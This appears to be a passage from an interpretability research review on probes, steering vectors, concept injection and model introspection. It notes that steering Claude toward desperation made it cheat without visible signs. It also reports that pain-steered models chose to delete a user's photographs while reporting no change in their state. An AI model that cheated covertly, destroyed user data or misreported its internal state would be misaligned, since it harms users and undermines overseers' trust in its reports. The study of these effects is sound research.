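Patching can make a direction look more important than it is. A probe can also read a distinction almost perfectly even though changing the direction it found doesn't change the answer. Later layers may not use the information, or they may use it for something the test doesn't measure. For example, steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat without sounding desperate.

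### What a direction needs to change the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, express the effect of a small step along a direction v as a product of three factors. Let r be 1 for every next token that expresses a concept and 0 for all others, let p be the model's current probabilities, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the tokens' scores. The total probability of the concept's tokens then changes by about

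σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × corr_p(r, Jv)

where σ_p and corr_p are the standard deviation and correlation over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the step changes the output at all. Responsiveness, the second, is small if the concept's tokens are almost impossible in this context or already almost certain. The last factor, alignment, is negative if the step mainly helps other tokens.

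Suppose "afraid" is the only token that expresses fear. It has a probability of 0.1, while "fine" has 0.8 and a third token has 0.1. The table shows the effect of several steps. In the third row, "afraid" starts at 0.001 instead of 0.1.

| What the step does | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in probability of "afraid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the score of "afraid" by 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | +0.09 |
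| Raises it by only 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 1 | +0.0009 |
| Raises it by 1 when "afraid" is very unlikely | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | +0.001 |
| Raises the score of "fine" by 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.67 | −0.08 |

A probe could detect fear equally well in all four cases, because its accuracy depends on the activations, not on what later layers do with them.

Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. A direction that works in one context can therefore fail in another. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the direction for green had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" but only 0.14 at the final token, where the model answers.

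Probe weights often point in directions that have little effect on later layers. Differences in means had 26% more capacity than probes. When Shafran and Geva restricted a probe to the 128 directions with the most influence on the output, its median steering score rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. Its detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But the restricted probes often steered no better than the difference in means, which is simpler and so remains a good default for steering.

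Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which parts of a single probe affect the model's answer. They split a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, although it changed the probe's output much more, and removing random features flipped 1%. Part of the gap between the first two groups is due to selection, because the researchers chose the first group for its estimated influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%.

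The direction that best detects a distinction can also be a poor choice for steering. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt that contradicted the user's message, for example by asking for JSON when the user asked for plain prose. A linear readout predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts. When they tried steering on four of the conflicts, the direction that separated the outcomes best raised obedience to the system prompt from 13.2% to 15.6%. The average of four probes, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0% at the best steering strength. None of the four probes came close to this alone, perhaps because averaging cancels whatever is specific to one conflict.

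A model may use a direction even when steering along it fails. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a direction that predicted a medical model's errors, but steering along it didn't correct them. Erasing the direction with LEACE lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model apparently used it for something.

### Real and invented entities

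Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied the gap in a setting unrelated to emotion. They asked Gemma 2-2B (instruction-tuned) 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Yet from layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000 on questions not used to train it.

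Some of this accuracy may come from the unusual names. The length of a name's input embedding alone classified 83% of the entities correctly. One attention head also separated obscure real entities from famous ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so the model may be tracking how familiar an entity is rather than whether it exists.

The researchers tried to make the model act on this information in several ways:

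| Intervention | Result for invented entities |
|---|---|
| Adding the difference in means between invented and real | More made-up answers |
| Adding a detection direction built from output tokens | Made-up answers fell from about 70% to 40% |
| Amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature for unfamiliar names | No change |
| Removing the 500 most discriminative neurons at layer 15 | No change |

The last result shows that the model doesn't need these 500 neurons, but the model may still use the distinction. The probe already worked at layer 5, so the residual stream contained the distinction before those neurons wrote to it, and MLPs in layers 18 to 25 strengthened it afterwards. Removing neurons at one layer was therefore unlikely to erase it.

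To compare detection with control, Galeone and colleagues needed a control direction, one that makes the model decline to answer. They built it by hand from the unembedding, averaging the vectors for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracting the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built a detection direction the same way, subtracting the average for confident openings ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1") from the average for cautious ones ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This"). The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The difference-in-means direction, which is computed from activations, had a cosine of −0.06 with the control direction.

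The figure of 0.12 may reflect the word lists more than the model. "I" and "The" appear on matching sides of both lists, while "It" appears on opposite sides. If the token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues found values from 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, and almost the same value before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). They used the same lists throughout, so we should expect similar values. This weakens their argument that an artefact of token choice would not recur across unrelated vocabularies. The −0.06 figure avoids the overlap but still depends on the handmade control direction.

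### Why the angle doesn't predict control

Galeone and colleagues concluded that the cosine between the direction that detects a behaviour and the direction that controls it doesn't predict whether the behaviour can be steered. Their steerable comparison case was the model's habit of wrapping JSON in code-block markers. Steering along the direction from the marker token to the opening-brace token removed the markers from every reply, while none of 100 random directions did. The same direction also detected whether the markers were coming, so using it as both detector and control gave a cosine of 1 by definition. A separate detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to the control direction, although the behaviour is very easy to steer. Measured with this kind of detector, the cosine was near the chance level for both the steerable behaviour and the unsteerable one.

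The two behaviours did differ in whether the control direction also worked as a detector. Its AUROC was about 1 for the code-block markers and about 0.7 for invented entities. Checking this may be a better test, but two behaviours are too few to establish a rule. The angle doesn't determine what a model does by default either, since Llama-3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, declined every question about an invented entity.

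Galeone and colleagues also rotated the handmade detection direction 15 degrees towards the control direction. On new questions, using the rotated direction raised the share of obviously invented entities that the model declined to discuss from 40% to 73%, and the share of plausible-sounding ones from 13% to 60%. It caused one wrong refusal in 55 questions about real entities. They didn't test the unrotated direction on these questions, but in a pilot with 20 invented entities, the model declined 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one, so the rotation itself may have contributed little.

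### Asking a model about injected pain

The entity experiment tests whether a readable signal affects behaviour at all. The pain direction does affect behaviour, and Ferrara tested whether models can also report it. Ferrara added the direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its reply, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The possible answers were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional change, and no change. The test used 120 tasks, four doses and three wordings of the question, one of which simply asked how the model felt.

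The experiment had controls for several ways of giving the right answer for the wrong reason:

- Sham runs followed the same procedure without adding a vector, which shows how often the model reports a change when there is none.
- Random directions matched to pain in their impact on the output test whether the model is only reacting to disruption.
- Text-only runs gave the model the same transcript, including the altered reply, with no vector. Steered replies can sound miserable, and a model could infer the state by reading them. Only a higher rate of correct reports with the vector than without it suggests that the model used its internal state.

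The table compares the models' answers with two other readouts. One is a probe on the last token before the report, and the other is a small adapter (a set of added weights) that Ferrara trained to name the injected state. The "fine-tuned" models were trained to stop denying feelings, as in the original button experiments.

| Model | Probe, pain against sadness | Same probe, text only | Steered trials in which the model named pain | Trained adapter |
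|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 58–62% | 4 of 1,440 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99–100% | 72–74% | 0 of 1,440 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 98–99% | 76–77% | 0 of 1,440 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 62–66% | 0 of 1,440 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned | 100% | 69% | 0 of 1,440 | Not tested |

Even Llama's four correct reports are probably not introspection, because it also named pain in three of the 120 matching text-only trials. The two versions of Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. Yet in the button task, they chose to delete the user's photographs instead of turning on a lamp in 80% and 83% of trials under pain, compared with 29% and 16% under sadness. Ferrara also asked about the model's state right after choices in which the harmful button promised relief. The version without fine-tuning didn't name pain in any of 1,212 reports, including 373 that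 followed a harmful choice.

The adapter shows that the information is available where the model forms its report. Ferrara trained it on transcripts that always contained the unsteered reply, so the words gave no clue, and tested it on new tasks. But the adapter seems to have learned to classify particular vectors rather than to describe states in general. When Ferrara trained adapters on six directions and tested them on five others, Llama named none correctly and Qwen named at most 6% correctly when the question used the training wording. The Qwen adapter called sadness "pain" every time. Training may therefore have created a new ability rather than revealed one the model already had.

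### What self-report can validate

A model's failure to report a change is poor evidence that the injected direction is inactive or mislabelled. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 reports, regardless of what Ferrara had injected, so its answers couldn't be used to tell good directions from bad ones.

A positive report can also mislead. Ferrara repeated the experiment with the vector still active during the question and the answer. At about the dose used in the original button experiments, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of reports. At two and a half times that dose, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of trials that asked about the tone of a neutral passage written by someone else. The vector evidently made the model more likely to write about pain whatever the question was, which would have looked like successful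 self-report if Ferrara had not asked the second question.

The models may also fail to report the state partly because the label "pain" doesn't fit it well. When Ferrara steered Llama on prompts ending in "I feel:", the model wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain. A model in this state might reasonably pass over "pain" in a list. A poor label can't explain why the models usually answered that nothing had changed, but a better one could produce more correct reports.

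In six of 20 comparisons with steering toward sadness or fear still active, the models named the emotion more often when describing themselves than when describing the neutral passage, by 1.7 to 30 percentage points. The result for pain therefore doesn't show that these models can never report an injected emotion.

### Models that detect injected concepts

Other experiments have had more success. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that some Claude models could, in certain conditions, notice and name known concepts injected into their activations. VentureBeat reported a success rate of about 20% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at the best layer and strength. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that open-weight models could detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify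 the concept. Ferrara found weaker evidence of this in Llama, which reported a change in 8 of 120 trials where the text alone did not prompt such a report, at the highest dose of pain and with one wording.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector at one of ten marked tokens, or at none, and asked the model where it had been added. They read the answer from the model's scores for the allowed labels. When a vector had been added, accuracy averaged 54% in Qwen3-4B, 44% in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 66% in Gemma-3-12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Random vectors of the same length gave accuracy below chance, so the models were not responding only to the size of the change. The averages are for favourable concepts, the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials.

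The study also found one way a model can contain information without reporting it. One or two attention heads in a later layer, which the researchers call router heads, help select the position the model names. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, the gate heads, influences whether it names a position at all. When Zou and colleagues replaced the gate heads' outputs with values from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still received information about the position. A similar gate might suppress reports of pain, but nobody has shown this.

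These findings are compatible with Ferrara's because detecting a change, locating it and naming its content are different tasks, and a model may manage one without the others. The result also depends on the concept. Ferrara's Qwen models gave slightly more probability to the right answer for injected joy, calm, ocean and music, but not for pain. One possible explanation is that the pain direction lies mostly outside the set of representations a model can report. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) argues that only a privileged set of representations is available for report, while most processing is not.

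### Readable early in training, usable later?

A model can learn to report information long after a probe can read it from the model's activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

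The size of the gap depends heavily on the set-up. Those figures are for a vector four times as long as a typical activation, added at layer 0. The researchers chose that layer partly because the finished model reported best there. When they added the vector at layer 6, the finished model was right only 37.7% of the time. The probe also beat chance in an untrained network with random weights, scoring 37.2% compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. A probe can therefore detect a large injected vector even when the model hasn't learned to represent anything. The same caution applies to Ferrara's probe, which only had to tell a few fixed vectors apart.

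Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked whether the ability to steer along a direction also arrives later than the ability to read it. The study covers six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Four families of tasks with a known right answer, none of them about psychological states, supplied the data. Xun followed three measures:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
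|---|---|---|
| Internal readability | AUROC of a linear probe for the right answer | At least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 |
| Behavioural readability | AUROC of the margin by which the model scores an answer above its best rival | In the 12B model, 0.524 at step 1,000 and 0.909 at step 143,000 |
| Causal efficacy | Change in that margin from adding the probe's direction, compared with random directions | Within two standard deviations of random in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training step |

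Xun uses "lagged coupling" for this pattern, in which a representation first becomes readable, later shows in the model's answers, and last, if at all, becomes an effective place to intervene. The order of the first two steps is well supported, because the probes worked almost immediately and the larger models' answers took much longer to improve. The last step is not well supported, because steering along these directions never became reliably effective. At the final training step, the result was within the range of random directions in all six models, so the experiments don't show the delayed effect that "lag" suggests.

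The five exceptions don't change this. About two of the 48 results would fall outside two standard deviations by chance. Four of the five were negative and came from the first 2,000 steps, so steering may really have had the opposite of the intended effect early on. The only positive one, in the 12B model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. It was also too small to trust, because no effect in the study exceeded 0.016 and the noise floor for the 12B model was 0.033.

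Xun fixed the hypotheses and decision rules in advance, which makes the negative results more credible. The main hypotheses concerned whether the onset of control shifts steadily with model size or training time, and both tests were indeterminate. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave results in the same direction but counted as "weak" under the study's rules. Xun also reports that reading came first in all 11 cases, but these were selected because their milestones followed the order under study.

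Xun's choice of steering direction also limits the conclusion. Xun steered along the probe's weights, but Haufe and colleagues showed that these need not match the direction in which the activations change with the state. Shafran and Geva's results suggest that such directions are also less likely to influence the output. Steering along the difference in mean activations might have changed the answers at some of the same training steps. The study therefore shows that an accurate probe can give a poor steering direction, but not that the model did not use what the probe detected.

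## Is there only one direction for a state?

Different prompts and methods give different directions for the same state. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour can't show which direction is right, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect on the output. If so, a vector that makes a model act desperate may not be the one that represents desperation.

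### Different vectors, same output

For a small enough dose, steering changes the output scores in proportion to the added vector:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here o is the list of next-token scores and, as before, J (the Jacobian) converts small changes in the activation h into changes in those scores. If Jv0 = 0, then J(v + v0) = Jv, so adding v0 to the steering vector v does not change its effect on the scores. All such vectors v0 make up the null space of J.

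Suppose the activation has three coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens, "help" and "fine". The row of J for "help" is (1, 0, 1) and the row for "fine" is (0, 1, 1). The vector n = (1, 1, −1) is in the null space of J because its dot product with each row is 0.

| Steering vector | Change in "help" | Change in "fine" | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v + n = (2, 1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.82 |
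| v − n = (0, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v − 2n = (−1, −2, 2) | 1 | 0 | −0.33 |

A vector perpendicular to v, or even one that points partly the opposite way, can have exactly the same effect as v. But removing the component along n from any of the four vectors leaves (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). The output therefore determines this part of the vector, and only the component along n can vary.

The argument works only if J has a null space. This isn't guaranteed, because a real vocabulary has far more tokens than the activation has coordinates. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians from each layer to the next in Llama 3.1 8B, using single-token inputs. The most amplified direction in a layer typically grew 100 to 1,000,000 times as much as the least amplified one. These ratios are finite, so the layers didn't erase any direction completely.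 Over all 32 layers, however, the effects became concentrated in about seven of the 4,096 dimensions. Most directions therefore have little effect rather than none, and a large change along one of them could still matter.

### Would no steering have passed the same test?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Each vector v was the difference in means over 50 pairs of prompts. They steered with v alone and with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it, then used classifiers to score the trait in the replies. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the absolute value of d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

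With 100 independent scores in each condition, chance alone would give an average of about 0.11. The test therefore found no clear difference, but a single comparison could easily miss a real difference of 0.2.

A larger problem is that equivalence to v means little if v's own effect is small. If v raised formality by only 0.1 standard deviations, not steering at all would also count as equivalent to v. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shifted behaviour and plot trait scores against dose, but they don't report how large the shifts were. The comparison should include the unsteered model, which ought to fail the equivalence test.

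The same doubt applies to their second experiment, which compared the difference in means, v, with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. The most negative cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and reversing this one would give a cosine of +0.54 and, to first order, the opposite effect on sentiment. If the original component matched v's effect, the reversed one would have the opposite effect to v despite pointing in a more similar direction. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector moved the score much.

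Some results also exceeded the threshold. With 50 random vectors per trait, Cohen's d averaged 0.27 for sentiment in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen. In a test of different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to higher variance in the classifier scores, but d already divides by the standard deviation.

### Was the random addition bound to be harmless?

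The random vectors had length 1, but the formula for v doesn't rescale v to that length. If v had length 5, adding a random vector would turn it by only 11 degrees. Even with a longer random vector, the sum still contains all of v, so it should push the trait the same way unless the random vector happens to oppose that push.

Small random changes may also have unusually little effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations in various directions and measured how much the activations at a late layer changed. Small rotations hardly changed them, and rotations in random directions changed them less than rotations in directions for concepts such as gender or wealth.

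Venkatesh and Kurapath's own measurements of the output scores show that their random vectors were not in the null space. They scaled these vectors to the length of v for this test. The table gives distances between lists of next-token scores.

| Model and trait | Change from v | Further change from random addition | Change from replacing v with a random vector | Reported ratio | Ratio expected without a null space |
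|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 128.0 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

A vector in the null space would cause no further change. Across all ten combinations of model and trait, the random addition changed the scores 54% to 105% as much as v did.

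The researchers instead emphasise the reported ratio, which is the further change divided by the change from replacing v. They take values below 1 as evidence of equivalence. But replacing v both removes its effect and adds a random one. If the two effects have sizes a and b and are perpendicular, the replacement changes the scores by √(a² + b²), so the ratio is b/√(a² + b²). This is always below 1, and is 0.71 when the effects are equally large. The last column shows that this arithmetic accounts for most of the result.

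They explain the stable trait scores by saying that a random vector changes the output diffusely, without pushing any trait consistently. That is plausible, but it means that the output changes in a way the classifier doesn't detect, whereas the theorem concerns vectors that don't change the output at all.

### Can the activations reveal the null space?

To estimate the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions along which the activations varied appreciably. They found 57 to 63 such directions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, and treated the rest as null.

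This count measures where activations vary, while J measures what later layers respond to. Suppose the second coordinate of an activation is 0 on every prompt, and the output is x1 + 10·x2. The method would class x2 as null, although steering along it has ten times the effect of steering along x1. Also, 200 activations, one per prompt, can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look null in any case. The published null shares of about 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen are also miscalculated. They match a width of 1,000, but the models' actual widths would give about 99% and 93%.

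There is some reason to expect a connection. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) points out that gradient descent changes a layer's weights only along activations the layer has received, so the learned part of the weights responds mainly to directions that occur in training. But the random starting weights can still respond to other directions, and 200 prompts cover only a small part of what a model saw in training. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the connection.

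### Can one vector be null for every prompt?

J also changes with the prompt. Suppose that in the toy example, a second prompt gives J the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Then v still raises "help" by 1, but v − n no longer changes either score. Only the zero vector leaves both scores unchanged on both prompts, so testing on both removes the ambiguity.

Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that diverse prompts could do this in principle. They argue that in practice the prompts share a null space fixed by the model's weights, but they assume this without measuring it. Shafran and Geva measured sensitivity directly in four models and found that it was highly concentrated in any one context, in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, but that these directions changed with the context. At early layers, the direction that best promoted a concept in one context was nearly perpendicular to the best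 direction in another. At later layers, it kept at most 40% of its alignment when moved between contexts.

If the sensitive directions vary between prompts, a large set of prompts should cover more of the space than a single prompt does. A vector is null for JᵀJ averaged over prompts only if it is null for every prompt. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimates that 1,990 of 2,304 directions matter for this average in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. This is weak evidence, because Sarkar and Deka inferred the number from sparse autoencoder features and its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well above the maximum possible. But it doesn't support the idea that most directions are null for every prompt.

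### Text vectors that work on images

Xing and colleagues provide better evidence that dissimilar vectors can have the same effect. In three vision-language models, they derived one vector for each of six emotions from written stories and another from images. The text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. They then added each kind of vector to the image tokens while the model identified the emotion in a face. The table gives the average change in log-probability for the added emotion, followed by the change for the other five. A rise of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

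| Model | Image-derived vector | Text-derived vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +4.96, −1.43 | +4.77, −1.09 | +0.19, +0.24 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +2.19, −0.52 | +1.88, −0.36 | +0.11, +0.11 |
| Ministral-3-8B | +1.29, −0.19 | +1.20, −0.23 | +0.02, −0.02 |

Here both vectors clearly have an effect, the effect is specific to the intended emotion, and random vectors don't reproduce it.

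But the two vectors may work for the same reason. Xing and colleagues built a subspace of at most five dimensions from what the emotion vectors had in common across models and sources. They then split each Qwen3-VL vector into the part inside this subspace and the part outside it. The inside part worked slightly better than the whole vector. The outside part had almost no effect, even though it made up roughly 60% of the vector's squared length on average.

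A shared component could explain the low cosines. If two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.5 along the same direction, and their remaining parts are perpendicular to each other, their cosine is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They still have the same effect if only the shared component matters. The result fits the theorem's distinction between active and inert parts, but it also suggests that the active part may be fairly well defined. The rest of each vector could still affect answers that the researchers did not test.

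Training vectors to produce the same effect can also give different directions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes steering vectors that make a model treat a codename as a known function, such as division by four. Vectors trained with different random seeds had low cosine similarity with one another.

### Narrowing the candidates

Two vectors with the same effect on the output may have different effects on the layers in between. Comparing those layers adds rows to J, which can shrink the null space but not enlarge it. Steering with the same vectors on more prompts also adds rows, as does measuring the scores of later tokens.

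Researchers can also use the activations themselves to choose between vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath allow the researcher to observe activations, but they define two vectors as equivalent if the outputs match. If desperate and calm prompts differ on average by (1, 0, 0), then (0, −1, 1) describes the difference poorly, even if it steers equally well. The difference in means doesn't fully determine the right direction, though, because it can include inert parts, as the emotion vectors did.

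Vectors for the same state from independent datasets should agree, and any difference between them can be compared with the distance between different concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) split the stories for each of 1,036 concepts in half and built a vector from each half. For every concept, the distance to the nearest other concept was at least 2.4 times the estimated noise, so sampling error doesn't explain the differences between concepts. However, both halves contained the same kind of story, so this doesn't test whether vectors agree across different kinds of text.

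When the sources differ more, directions for the same state can be barely more similar than directions for different states. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions in a speech model from two groups of speakers. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, which would look like good agreement on its own, but "angry" from one group had a cosine of 0.60 with "surprise" from the other. For "sad", the cosine between the two groups' directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the closest other emotion. The size of this margin separated the emotions that steered towards their own target from those that didn't. Agreement can't show that a model uses the direction, though. In Qwen-3.5 9B, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* found cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors that had no effect on behaviour.

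Tracing components can help separate the remaining candidate directions. Suppose neurons and heads write one candidate more strongly on desperate prompts than on calm ones, and later components read it. That candidate explains the behaviour better than a vector that only has the right effect when a researcher adds it. Removing those components should then weaken the behaviour.

### A line or a subspace?

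A difference in means always gives a single line, even when the state takes several forms. Suppose calm prompts give the activation (0, 0), agitated desperation gives (1, 1) and hopeless desperation gives (1, −1). If the two forms are equally common, the difference in means is (1, 0). Both forms project equally onto this line, so it detects desperation perfectly. But adding the difference to a calm activation produces (1, 0), which matches neither form, and removing the component along the line from the desperate activations leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a later layer could still distinguish from calm. Removing the state in this example requires a two-dimensional subspace.

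Braun describes a simple check for this, which is to compute the cosine between each matched pair's activation difference and the average difference. In the example, every cosine is 0.71. Low cosines can also come from noise, so researchers should test whether the second dimension helps on new prompts, and does so more than a random dimension would.

A subspace is also the natural way to describe a family of states, such as the six emotions in the vision-language models. That subspace has five dimensions because subtracting the average of the six emotion vectors from each one removes a dimension, so the number isn't evidence of how many dimensions emotion has. Each emotion had its own direction within the subspace.

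Some directions within a subspace may matter more than others. In a purely linear account, the size of the response to v depends on vᵀJᵀJv, which gives no special status to the many concept directions that a model may store. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a more general formula, in which each direction's contribution depends on the projection raised to a power p. If p is 2, an equal mixture of two equally effective directions works as well as either alone. They found a p of about 2.3 for concept directions in six models, and about 2 for random directions and principal components. At 2.3, the mixture must be about 5% larger to have the same effect. This small difference is evidence that some individual directions function as units in models, which a description of the subspace alone would miss.
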